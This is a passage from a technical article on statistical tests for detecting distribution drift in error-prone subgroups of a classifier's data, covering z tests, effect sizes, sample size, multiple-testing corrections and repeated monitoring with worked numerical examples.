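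Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, meaning that the disease has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as before. The program then still detects the same fraction of sick patients and raises false alarms for the same fraction of healthy ones. For two classes, this gives

share reported sick = (detection rate) · q + (false alarm rate among the healthy) · (1 − q)

where q is the true share of sick patients. The hospital knows everything except q and can solve for it. Replacing "reported sick" with "in the subgroup" and "sick" with "misclassified" turns this into the fixed-mix equation.

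Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, identifies the method with "adjusted classify and count", a standard way to estimate how common each class is in unlabeled data. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) states the equation for sets of inputs in general, not only a classifier's list of positives, and warns that it holds only under label shift. The paper adds that most reports of the method's performance come from controlled tests in which that assumption was true.

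A fixed mix of errors can arise naturally. Lipton and colleagues consider a program whose only input is whether a patient coughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of patients have pneumonia, and that 80% of those patients and 10% of all others cough. Only 7.5% of coughing patients have pneumonia, so the most accurate program predicts that nobody has it and misclassifies exactly those who do. Coughing patients are a weak subgroup and make up 10.7% of all patients.

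An epidemic then raises the share of sick patients to 10%. The coughing subgroup grows to 17%, and the program's error rate rises from 1% to 10%. An analyst who assumed fixed error rates would predict 1.5%. The fixed-mix calculation gives exactly 10%, because all the mistakes have one cause, which has become more common.

But label shift in the disease usually changes the mix of errors. If the program also raised false alarms, it would misclassify healthy patients as well as sick ones. An epidemic would add missed cases without adding false alarms, so the typical inputs of misclassified patients would change. The equation for errors would then be wrong even though the equation for the disease was right.

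For data like the census data, assuming fixed error rates is the better default. The classifier's mistakes there have no single cause, and a subgroup probably grows because the data includes different people. For a disease outbreak or a new type of fraud, the same assumption could badly underestimate the damage.

### A direction but no magnitude

If the error rate is higher inside the subgroup than outside, then P(S | error) is also greater than P(S | correct), so growth in the subgroup's share implies a higher error rate under either assumption. This is the best justification for the one-sided test. It does not justify reporting how much the error rate has risen, since the same change in share is consistent with a rise of one point or a tripling.

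More data does not remove the ambiguity. An estimator of class shares is Fisher consistent if it would be exactly right given the whole population instead of a sample. Adjusted classify and count has this property under label shift, but Tasche (2017) shows in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that an estimator can have it under one type of shift and lack it under another. With a billion records in D2, the analyst would know the subgroup's share almost perfectly and still have to choose between 16% and 46%.

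No method avoids this choice. Moreo proves that, with two classes, predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data is equivalent to estimating how common each class is. Among records the classifier labels positive, its accuracy is the fraction that are actually positive. A method that could always infer accuracy from inputs alone could therefore also infer how many patients are sick, which Lipton and colleagues call impossible without assumptions about what has changed.

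The analyst can test the fixed-mix assumption against the inputs of D2. Under the assumption, S's share of D2 must lie between P(S | correct) and P(S | error), so growth to 25% would rule it out in the running example. With several subgroups, each gives an estimate of the new error rate, and the estimates must agree apart from sampling noise. A broader check that Lipton and colleagues suggest for label shift also works here. The analyst re-weights the reference records so that 46% of them are misclassified, then compares their inputs with those of D2. A clear mismatch is evidence against a fixed mix, but a good match is only weak evidence for it, because pure input shift can produce the same inputs.

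To control false alarms, Amoukou and colleagues rely on a third assumption, that flagged records with a low error do not make up a larger share of the new data than of the reference data. Any growth in the flagged group's share must then come from high-error records. In the running example, the correctly classified members of the subgroup make up 6.5% of D1, so they can make up at most 6.5% of D2. Since the whole subgroup makes up 15% of D2, its misclassified members must make up at least 8.5% of D2, compared with 3.5% of D1.

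This is a lower bound on the mistakes inside the subgroup, and the overall error rate could still fall if the classifier improved enough elsewhere. The assumption is also much riskier for a weak subgroup than for the group that Amoukou and colleagues flag. If a group with 20% low-error records grows from 10% to 15% of the data and its makeup stays the same, its low-error records rise from 2% to 3% of the data, which breaks the assumption only slightly. In the example subgroup, 65% of records are correctly classified, and the same growth raises them from 6.5% to 9.75% of the data. Few weak subgroups consist mostly of mistakes, so this guarantee does not automatically apply to the drift method.

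### Many overlapping subgroups

With several subgroups, growth can mislead even if every relevant error rate stays fixed. Ackerman and colleagues describe such a case themselves. If many misclassified records belong to several subgroups in D1 and fewer do in D2, every subgroup can grow although the total number of mistakes falls. They give no numbers, but two invented subgroups, A and B, are enough to show it:

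| Records | Count in D1 | Count in D2 | Error rate in both | Mistakes in D1 | Mistakes in D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both A and B | 100 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 24 |
| Only in A | 20 | 100 | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| Only in B | 20 | 100 | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| In neither | 860 | 760 | 10% | 86 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 154 | 140 |

A and B each grow from 120 records to 140, while the overall error rate falls from 15.4% to 14.0%. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, a one-sided test would give each subgroup a p-value of about 0.00001. The test would correctly detect that the subgroups had grown, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier had become less accurate. Exchanging D1 and D2 gives the opposite failure, in which both subgroups shrink while the error rate rises.

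Ackerman and colleagues believe this is unlikely in general, "particularly with many slices", and say that working out the overlaps among many subgroups would take much more computation. They do not test whether it is unlikely.

This is partly right. The shares of all the subgroups add up to the average number of subgroups that a record belongs to, which rises from 0.24 to 0.28 in the example. Suppose each membership added the same amount to the error rate, with rates of 10% in neither subgroup, 20% in one and 30% in both. The overall error rate would then rise from 12.4% to 12.8%, however the overlap changed. The counterexample works only because records in both subgroups have a much higher error rate than adding the two separate effects would give.

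Such combinations are not unusual, though. In the artificial dataset that Pastor and colleagues built, the error rate doubled with the second matching condition and again with the third. Subgroup finders also search for combinations of features because some mistakes appear only when those features occur together.

Growth in many subgroups is also weak evidence that mistakes have increased, because many subgroups are near-copies of one another. For the Adult dataset, Ackerman and colleagues report 202 subgroups from FreaAI's two-feature decision trees, averaging about 2,682 of the 14,653 records each, so the average record belongs to about 37 subgroups. If the analyst replaced A and B with fifty slightly different versions of each, a hundred subgroups could grow while the number of mistakes fell.

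*Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023), a later IBM paper, addresses the overlap for a different purpose, which is to give developers a manageable result. FreaAI may find several thousand subgroups, which together often cover much of the dataset, so the paper merges selected subgroups into one set. Its most successful algorithm repeatedly adds the subgroup with the highest ratio of new mistakes to new correctly classified records, until the set reaches a size limit of at most 20% of the data.

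A merged set has one share and one error rate, so the weighted average applies to it directly. In a toy example from the paper, the classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 records, and the merged set contains 37 of those records and 13 of the mistakes. The set's error rate is 35%, compared with 3.8% for the other records. If the set's share doubled and both rates stayed fixed, the overall error rate would rise from 5.0% to 6.2%.

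Merging the subgroups does not resolve the counterexample, however. The union of A and B grows from 140 records to 240, and assuming fixed error rates for the union would give an overall error rate of 19.3%, when the true rate is 14.0%. The estimate is wrong because the union does not distinguish records in both subgroups from records in only one.

Counting memberships keeps that information and takes little extra computation, because the analyst already has to check every record against every rule to calculate the shares. With 187 rules and about 7,300 records, as in the Adult experiments, that is around 1.4 million simple checks. She does not need to examine every intersection of the 187 subgroups, since a dataset cannot contain more distinct membership patterns than records. She can group the D1 records by how many subgroups they belong to, measure the error rate in each group, and apply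 those rates to the group sizes in D2. In the example this gives exactly 14.0%. Reweighting estimators such as Mandoline extend this idea. She should remove near-copies from the list of subgroups before counting, because otherwise a high count may only mean that the finder returned the same weakness many times.

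## Testing whether one subgroup has changed in size

Before drawing any conclusion about errors, the analyst has to decide whether the observed growth in D2 is larger than chance would produce. For a single subgroup, this means comparing two proportions, and Ackerman and colleagues use the standard test for doing so.

### The two-proportion z test

Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of records in D1 and D2 that satisfy the rule. The observed shares are p1 = n1/N1 and p2 = n2/N2. The null hypothesis is that the true shares are equal, π2 = π1. If so, both datasets estimate the same number, and the best estimate pools them:

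p = (n1 + n2) / (N1 + N2)

The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is then

SE = √( p · (1 − p) · (1/N1 + 1/N2) )

and the test statistic is the observed difference measured in standard errors:

z = (p2 − p1) / SE

This is the formula in *Difference of Proportion Hypothesis Test*, a reference page from NIST, the US standards agency, except that the order of subtraction is reversed. When the samples are large and the null hypothesis is true, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution. It then exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time, and falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 also about 5% of the time.

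The invented subgroup from the previous section has 10% of the records and an error rate of 35%. If each dataset has 7,326 records, half the number in the Adult data, and 733 records satisfy the subgroup's rule in D1 and 861 in D2, the share has risen from 10.0% to 11.75%. The pooled share is 10.9% and the standard error is 0.51 percentage points, so z is about 3.4 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0003.

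Counts are whole numbers, while the normal distribution is continuous. Yates's continuity correction adjusts for this by moving the difference toward zero by ½ · (1/N1 + 1/N2). Here this is equivalent to reducing the growth from 128 records to 127, which lowers z to 3.37 and raises the p-value to about 0.0004. The 2021 experiments on rising error rates used this correction.

The correction makes little difference unless the samples are small. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated 10,000 comparisons with 500 people per group. The correction lowered the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 4.7% and the power from 81% to 79%.

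A worse mistake is to treat the reference share as if it were known exactly. This leaves D1's sampling error out of the calculation and gives a z of 5.0 instead of 3.4. With datasets of equal size and no real change, a one-sided test at 0.05 would then raise an alarm about 12% of the time. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, found that the same mistake causes more false alarms with the population stability index (PSI), a measure companies often use to compare how records are spread over categories. With five categories and equal sample sizes, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to about 32%.

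### Growth only, or any change

An analyst looking for a likely rise in errors uses the one-sided test (π2 > π1), which rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when z is above 1.645. An analyst looking for any change in the size of an error-prone region uses the two-sided test (π2 ≠ π1), which rejects it at the same level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When z is positive, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value for growth, or about 0.0007 in the example.

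The one-sided test cannot detect that a subgroup has shrunk. Usually that is harmless, because fewer records in an error-prone subgroup should mean fewer mistakes. But suppose a new payroll system leaves the weekly hours blank for a third of the people. Those people no longer satisfy a rule that requires more than 40 hours, so the subgroup shrinks. The classifier may be doing much worse on records with a missing feature, and the one-sided test would not flag the change.

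An analyst who picks the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data doubles her false alarm rate, because she will always pick the direction in which the share moved. Running a one-sided and a two-sided test, each at 0.05, and acting on either gives a false alarm rate of 7.5%. If she cares mostly about growth but wants some protection against broken data, she can divide the 5% unequally in advance, for example 4% for growth (z above 1.75) and 1% for shrinkage (z below −2.33).

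### Significance does not rank harm

Now suppose the subgroup had grown to 15% of D2, or 1,099 records. Then z would be about 9.1 and the one-sided p-value about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. It is tempting to conclude that this is a far more serious problem than the growth to 11.75%. Whether it is depends on why the subgroup grew:

| Growth in share | z | New error rate if the rates inside and outside stay fixed | New error rate if the input mix among errors and among correct records stays fixed |
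|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11.75% | 3.4 | 15.3% | 26% |
| 10% to 15% | 9.1 | 16.0% | 46% |

The old error rate was 14.9%. Subgroup growth with a z of 9.1 could add one mistake per hundred records, while growth with a z of 3.4 could add eleven.

The ranking can fail even if the analyst knows that the error rates have stayed fixed, as two of the real Adult subgroups show. If the subgroup with capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934 doubles from 61 records to 122, again with 7,326 records in each dataset, z is 4.5 and the overall error rate rises by 0.14 points. If instead the subgroup aged 33 to 64 grows from 4,269 records to 4,469, z is only 3.4, but the overall error rate rises by 0.35 points. The formula for z contains no error rates, so z does not measure how much a subgroup's growth raises the overall error rate.

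*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the absolute effect in natural units first and using the p-value as support. Ba also advises against reporting a rejection without an estimate of the effect's size and a confidence interval. In the example, the subgroup's share rose by 1.75 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.8 points. The interval does not assume that the two shares are equal, so its standard error uses a separate estimate of each share and differs slightly from the one in the test (Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* explains the distinction).

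This interval corresponds to a rise in the overall error rate of 0.2 to 0.6 points if the error rates are fixed, or 5 to 17 points if the mix is fixed. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the reference error rates, but they don't overlap, which suggests that sampling noise is a smaller problem than not knowing which assumption holds.

### Cohen's h and borrowed thresholds

Ackerman and colleagues suggest Cohen's h as a possible replacement for the p-value. It is a measure of effect size for two proportions:

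h = 2 · arcsin √π2 − 2 · arcsin √π1

The arcsine puts all proportions on a scale where sampling noise is about equally large everywhere. On the ordinary scale, a share near 50% fluctuates much more than a share near 1%. For large samples, h is related to the test statistic by

z ≈ h · √( N1 · N2 / (N1 + N2) )

So h is roughly what remains of z after removing the amount of data.

For growth from 10% to 11.75%, h is about 0.056. An h of 0.2 is customarily called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that standard this growth is negligible, although the error rate may have risen from 14.9% to 26%. A subgroup that grows from 10% to 15% has an h of 0.15, and it would have to reach 16.8% for h to reach 0.2.

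Jacob Cohen, who proposed the labels for behavioral research, told readers to prefer values based on experience in their own field. That advice applies to drift detection because the labels don't reflect how many mistakes a subgroup contains. For two datasets of given sizes, h also ranks subgroups in nearly the same order as z, so it would again put the capital gains subgroup ahead of the age subgroup.

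The footnote that defines h in the 2021 paper omits the factor 2. The 2022 book by Ackerman and colleagues repeats this formula next to the customary thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The omission would not matter if the analyst only compared values of h with each other, but it halves every value she compares with the thresholds. For instance, h in the example falls to 0.028. A subgroup that starts at 10% would have to reach 24.8% to count as even a small change, which is impossible with a fixed mix of errors because the share then cannot exceed 23.5%.

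The PSI has a similar problem. Practitioners commonly read a value below 0.10 as little change and a value of 0.25 or more as a reason to act. Ba notes that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that their error rates vary with the sample sizes and the number of categories. With records divided into those inside and outside the subgroup, the PSI is 0.003 if the subgroup's share grows to 11.75% and 0.023 if it grows to 15%. The share would have to reach about 21% for the PSI to cross 0.10, and by then, with a fixed mix, the classifier would be wrong about 86% of the time.

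### Testing against a minimum change that matters

Large samples can make trivial differences significant, which is called the vanishing p-value problem. An analyst can avoid it by choosing a margin δ, the smallest growth that matters, and testing the null hypothesis π2 − π1 ≤ δ instead of exact equality. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that the problem makes hypothesis testing "worthless for many big data applications". Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, describe this kind of null hypothesis for clinical trials, where a new treatment may have to beat the old one by a certain amount to be worth adopting.

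For large samples the statistic is

z = (p2 − p1 − δ) / SE

with the two shares estimated separately in the standard error, since the null hypothesis no longer makes them equal. With a margin of one percentage point, growth from 733 to 861 records gives a z of 1.45 and a one-sided p-value of 0.07. There is strong evidence that the subgroup has grown, but not quite enough that it has grown by more than a point. More data would settle the question. If the true growth is above the margin, the p-value will approach 0, and if it is below, the p-value will approach 1.

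The margin should be based on the rise in errors that would make someone act. Suppose a bank would retrain its classifier if the error rate rose by one point. With fixed error rates, the subgroup would have to grow by 4.5 points to cause that rise, and even growth to 15% would not significantly exceed the margin (p is about 0.17). With a fixed mix, growth of 0.16 points would be enough, and growth to 11.75% would significantly exceed the margin (p is about 0.001). To set a margin, the analyst therefore has to state which assumption she is using, although the ambiguity about what growth means remains. At these sample sizes, a margin of 0.16 points is so close to zero that the ordinary test is nearly as good.

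With a margin, the analyst can also show that a subgroup has *not* grown much. Suppose D2 had contained 740 records from the subgroup instead of 861. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the growth would be 0.9 points, so the analyst could rule out growth of one point or more. Failing to reject equality would not justify that conclusion.

### How many records the test needs

For a given growth from π1 to π2, the number of records needed in each dataset is approximately

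N = (z_α + z_β)² · [ π1(1 − π1) + π2(1 − π2) ] / (π2 − π1)²

Here z_α is the rejection threshold, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 0.05, and z_β depends on the desired power and is 0.84 for 80%. Detecting growth from 10% to 11.75% takes about 3,900 records in each dataset with a one-sided test and about 5,000 with a two-sided test. The continuity correction that *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* gives for epidemiological studies adds about 110 records to the one-sided figure.

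The formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares, so small changes take many records to detect. Detecting growth from 10% to 15% takes about 540 records per dataset, while detecting growth from 10% to 11% takes about 11,600. Changes in small subgroups also take many records to detect. For growth from 1% to 1.175%, the same relative increase as in the example, the analyst needs about 43,000 records in each dataset.

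General tests also need much more data when a change affects only part of the data. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests typically detected added noise with 50 new images when all of them were noisy, but needed 10,000 when only 10% were.

With 7,326 records in each dataset, the test would detect growth from 10% to 11.75% about 96% of the time. The smallest increase it would detect with 80% power is about 1.3 points. With a fixed mix, that increase corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 14.9% to about 23%.

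Ba sensibly proposes that, before interpreting a negative result, analysts calculate the power to detect the smallest change that matters and treat the result as uninformative if the power is below 80%. The 80% threshold is a convention, and a hospital that wants to rule out a dangerous change might reasonably demand 95%.

A large D2 cannot make up for a small D1. Ba derives a minimum reference size below which no amount of new data gives the desired power, because the old share itself is too uncertain. The same reasoning applies here. To detect growth from 10% to 11.75% with 80% power:

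- With 7,326 reference records, the analyst needs about 2,800 new ones.
- With 2,500 reference records, she needs roughly 8,000 new ones.
- With fewer than about 1,800 reference records, no number of new ones is enough.

She should measure the old shares on a held-out reference sample. These numbers then apply to that sample, not to all of D1, so she should consider them when deciding how much of D1 to hold out.

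### Small counts

The normal approximation becomes unreliable when few records fall in the subgroup. Penn State requires at least 10 records inside the subgroup and 10 outside it in each dataset. Small datasets often fail this requirement. For example, half of the mammography data in the 2021 paper is 284 images, so a subgroup with 2% of them has about six.

Suppose such a subgroup contains 6 of the 284 images in D1 and 14 of the 284 in D2. The plain z test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034, which is significant at 0.05. Fisher's exact test avoids the z test's normal approximation. It takes the total of 20 subgroup images as given and uses the hypergeometric distribution, as FreaAI's filter does, to calculate the probability that a random division of all 568 images into two equal halves puts 14 or more of the 20 in D2. This probability is 0.054, which is not significant. The z test with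 the continuity correction gives almost the same p-value, 0.056, because the correction brings the approximation closer to the hypergeometric distribution. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* points out that many criticisms of Fisher's test therefore also apply to the corrected test.

The main criticism of Fisher's test is that it is too cautious. Its actual false alarm rate is often well below 0.05, which reduces its power. Baas and colleagues construct an exact test that maximizes average power while keeping the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. It gains up to 35% in power over Fisher's test. However, it is practical to compute only for up to about 300 records in total, and the mammography example has 568.

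For larger samples, they recommend the mid-p version of Fisher's test as the best alternative without an exact guarantee. Its p-value is half the probability of the observed result plus the full probability of more extreme ones, which comes to 0.037 in the example. Since three reasonable methods give p-values on both sides of 0.05, 20 images are too few to decide, and the analyst should collect more before anyone acts.

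### Dependent records

All these calculations assume that the records are independent, which is often untrue of medical data. Suppose each dataset of 7,326 images comes from about 1,830 patients with four images each, and the subgroup rule uses the patient's age. A patient's four images are either all inside the subgroup or all outside it, so each dataset contains only about 1,830 independent observations. The standard error doubles, z falls from 3.4 to 1.7, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.0003 to about 0.045. An analyst who treated the images as independent would get false alarms about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

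In general, with m records per patient, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two records of the same patient in whether they fall in the subgroup. It is 1 for a rule on age and lower for a rule on something that varies between images, such as the brightness of the scan. If ρ is 0.5 and each patient has four images, the factor is 2.5 and z is about 2.1.

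If a rule uses only fixed patient features, the simplest solution is to count patients instead of images. For other rules, the analyst can estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing patients at random, with replacement, from each dataset, keeping all of each patient's images together, and measuring how much the difference in shares varies. Similar clusters arise when one customer applies for several loans or a factory sensor records the same fault every second.

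Dependence between the datasets has a different effect. If a bank compares the same 7,326 customers in two different years, most of them will be inside the subgroup both times or outside it both times. The ordinary test treats the two years as unrelated samples and overestimates the noise. McNemar's test instead uses only the customers who moved. If 200 entered the subgroup and 72 left, the net growth is again 128, but

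z = (200 − 72) / √(200 + 72) ≈ 7.8

instead of 3.4. This is evidence about those particular customers. It does not show that new applicants have changed in the same way.

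## Reaching one decision from many subgroups and repeated checks

In the 2021 experiments, FreaAI found an average of 187 weak subgroups in half of the Adult data, so an analyst who tested each one would have to reach one decision from about 187 p-values. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, testing each subgroup at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time with 20 subgroups and almost every time with 187.

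### Holm's procedure and the smallest p-value

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it at or below α is the Bonferroni correction, which treats a p-value as significant only if it is at most α/K, where K is the number of tests. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Each unchanged subgroup has at most an α/K chance of a false alarm, and there are at most K such subgroups, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α.

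This limit holds even if the subgroups overlap. Two subgroups that share most of their records tend to raise false alarms together, so the sum counts some false alarms twice and the true rate is below α.

Ackerman and colleagues use Holm's procedure, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction with the same guarantee. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/K, the second with α/(K − 1), the third with α/(K − 2), and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant.

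For example, suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two p-values are below their thresholds, but the third is not, so the procedure stops there. With Bonferroni, the threshold would be 0.010 for all five, and only the first would be significant.

The looser thresholds are safe because the procedure reaches them only after rejecting other null hypotheses. Suppose K₀ of the K subgroups have not changed, and consider the first time the procedure wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for one of them. Until then, it can have rejected the null hypotheses only for the K − K₀ changed subgroups, so the threshold is at most α/K₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the K₀ unchanged subgroups to have a p-value of at most α/K₀. Adding the probabilities for these K₀ subgroups, as before,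 shows that this happens with probability at most α, however much the subgroups overlap.

The 2021 paper's rule is to report drift if any subgroup is significant. Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with α/K and stops if it is larger, so the rule leads to the same decision as Bonferroni. Holm's later steps can only identify more subgroups that have changed. The 2022 book by Ackerman and colleagues describes the procedure as producing a single p-value, which for this decision is K times the smallest subgroup p-value.

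The same rule appears in other kinds of drift detection. *You've Changed* (2025) compared many features of a language model's text to check whether the provider had modified the model, and reported a change if any Bonferroni-corrected test was significant.

### What the correction costs

With 187 subgroups, α/K is about 0.00027. In the running example, a subgroup grew from 733 to 861 of 7,326 records, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0004 with the continuity correction. That is strong evidence for a single test, but it is above the threshold for 187 tests. Multiplying it by 187 gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.07, which is above 0.05.

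The table shows how the number of subgroups affects the test's ability to detect growth from 10% to 11.75%:

| Subgroups tested | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Records needed in each dataset for 80% power | Power with 7,326 records in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3,900 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 8,400 | 72% |
| 187 | 0.00027 | 11,700 | 48% |
| 771 | 0.000065 | 13,800 | 34% |

The last row uses the average number of subgroups that FreaAI found in the frog data. The first few subgroups add the most to the number of records needed. Going from one subgroup to 20 more than doubles it, while going from 187 to 771 adds less than a fifth. The table assumes that only one subgroup has grown. If many have grown, the test has more chances to find one of them.

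Ackerman and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that Holm's procedure may be too sensitive to changes in very few subgroups. The two Adult subgroups from the previous section show that it can be both too sensitive and not sensitive enough. The rule detects drift when the small capital gains subgroup doubles, which has a p-value of about 0.000003. It misses the growth of the age subgroup, which has a p-value of about 0.0004, even though that growth adds more than twice as many mistakes if error rates stay fixed.

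The rule also fits poorly with the paper's argument from growth in many subgroups, because it reports drift when a single one has grown.

### Giving some subgroups more weight

Ackerman and colleagues plan to try weighted corrections that favor larger subgroups or those with higher error rates. In a weighted Bonferroni test, each subgroup gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and subgroup i is significant if its p-value is at most its weight times α. The thresholds still add up to α, so the guarantee holds however the subgroups overlap, as long as the analyst sets the weights without using the data she will test. The records used to search for the subgroups are a good source for the weights if she runs the test on a held-out sample.

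Giving a few subgroups more weight lowers the thresholds for the rest only slightly. If the age subgroup gets ten times the equal weight, its threshold rises to 0.0027 and its growth becomes significant, while the other 186 thresholds fall by only about 5%. The weights can sensibly be based on how much the overall error rate would rise if each subgroup grew by a plausible amount, which neither size nor error rate alone measures.

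### Using the overlap

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests overlap, but they don't take the overlap into account, so they can be stricter than necessary. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) gives a simple example. A classifier with two classes predicts one class more often exactly when it predicts the other less often, so testing both classes for change repeats the same test. Bonferroni still halves the threshold, which makes the actual false alarm rate at most α/2. The researchers therefore propose adapting the significance level to the dataset.

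A permutation test does this for weak subgroups:

1. Compute z for every subgroup and record the largest value.
2. Pool the records of both datasets and randomly divide them into two sets of the original sizes. Each record keeps its membership in every subgroup.
3. Compute every z again and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles whose largest z is at least the observed one) / 10,000.

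The permutation test shuffles whole records, so the subgroups overlap in the shuffled data as they do in the real data. Suppose the finder returned 100 rules, of which 50 were near-copies of one subgroup and 50 were near-copies of another, unrelated subgroup. Bonferroni would require a z of about 3.29, while the permutation test would require about 1.95, roughly what two tests would need. If the 187 Adult rules behaved like 40 independent tests (an invented figure), the p-value threshold would be about 0.0013 instead of 0.00027, and the running example would count as drift.

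The test assumes that if nothing has changed, any record could equally well have been in either dataset. Repeated images of one patient break this assumption, so the analyst should shuffle patients instead of images. With 187 rules and 14,652 records, 10,000 shuffles take about 27 billion additions, which is practical on an ordinary computer.

### Combining the p-values

The largest z ignores the other 186 subgroups. If many have grown slightly, a test that adds up their evidence can detect a change that no single subgroup reveals. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

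X = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ

If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Weak subgroups overlap heavily, so their tests are far from independent. For instance, if the finder returns ten copies of one subgroup with an unremarkable p-value of 0.10, the combined p-value is about 0.0008. With ten identical copies, the false alarm rate at α = 0.05 is 21%.

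*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports simulations of a related problem, counting how many datasets show a real effect. With 100 independent datasets and no real effects, a count based on Fisher's method was too high in 2% of runs. The researchers concluded that Bonferroni was necessary when some of the datasets were dependent.

Simes' test is a compromise that reports a change if, for any j, the j-th smallest p-value is at most j · α/K. With 187 subgroups, ten p-values of 0.0025 would be enough to report drift, while Holm's procedure would find nothing. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of overlap. For example, when two subgroups have no records in common, a larger share of the dataset for one leaves less for the other, so their test statistics are negatively related.

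The safest way to use Fisher's sum is to compare the observed value with the values from the shuffled datasets instead of with the chi-squared distribution. The test is then sensitive to growth across many subgroups without assuming that their p-values are independent. An analyst who follows the 2021 argument about such growth should remove near-copies from the list of subgroups and then prefer this test to the smallest p-value.

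### One share for all the subgroups

Another option is to test only the share of records that belong to at least one weak subgroup, which requires no correction because there is only one test. But when the finder returns many large subgroups, their union can cover most of the dataset. The share then has little room to grow and is noisier.

Suppose the union covers 60% of D1, and a subgroup inside it grows from 10% to 11.75% of the data. If the matching decline is entirely outside the union, the union grows to 61.75%. With 7,326 records in each dataset, the test detects this growth about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for 187 corrected tests. If half of the decline is in other weak subgroups, power falls to about 29%. If all of it is, the union's share does not change.

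The merged set from the 2023 IBM paper, limited to 20% of the records, works better here. If its share grows from 20% to 21.75%, the test detects the change about 83% of the time. The analyst then learns that the error-prone part of the data has grown, but must check the individual rules to find out where.

### Why the reference shares need separate records

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a biased reference share. The 2021 method's reference shares can be biased because it searches D1 for subgroups and then measures their sizes on the same records. FreaAI requires a minimum size, uses a significance filter that favors large subgroups, and starts its ranges where records are most crowded. Each of these makes it more likely to select a subgroup that has too many records in D1 by chance. Selecting for a high error rate need not inflate the sizes, because a subgroup's observed error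 rate can be high by chance whether the subgroup is large or small.

The effect is strongest in small datasets. Suppose a kind of mammogram makes up 2% of the population, so a dataset of 284 images contains about six on average. If the finder only considers subgroups of at least eight images, it can select this one only when D1 contains unusually many, about nine on average. D2 will still contain about six on average, so the subgroup appears to have shrunk by a third, although the population is the same.

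In larger datasets the bias is smaller relative to the subgroup, but it can still matter because the test is more precise. Suppose selection inflates the reference share of a 10% subgroup by half a percentage point on average, with the usual sampling noise around that. With 7,326 records in each dataset and no real change, the two-sided test at 0.05 then raises a false alarm about 17% of the time, almost always because the subgroup appears to have shrunk. The false alarm rate of the one-sided test for growth falls to about 0.4%, but its power to detect growth to 11.75% also falls, from 96% to about 78%.

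The permutation test cannot correct this bias. To imitate the selection, the analyst would have to rerun the finder on every shuffled reference dataset, but those datasets would include records from D2 that have no target values. Measuring the shares on a held-out reference sample corrects the bias.

That sample needs target values only to confirm the error rates. A bank with 10,000 labeled loan applications from the reference period and 50,000 unlabeled ones from the same population can search the labeled applications for error-prone subgroups and measure each subgroup's share on the unlabeled ones. This removes the bias and reduces the noise in the reference shares.

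### Checking every week

So far the analyst has compared D1 with D2 once. A hospital that monitors a classifier will want to repeat the comparison as new patients arrive, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

The weekly tests are nearly independent if the reference sample is much larger than each week's data. If it is only as large as one week's data, its sampling error affects every comparison. If the reference share is too low by chance, the subgroup seems to have grown week after week, and if it is too high, false alarms are rare. This dependence lowers the probability of at least one false alarm in a year to about 47%, but it also means that repeated alarms confirm one another less than they seem to.

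Repeatedly testing a growing dataset causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated draws that equaled 1 with probability 0.6 and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for the average. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong at most about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recomputed it as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000, the probability that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

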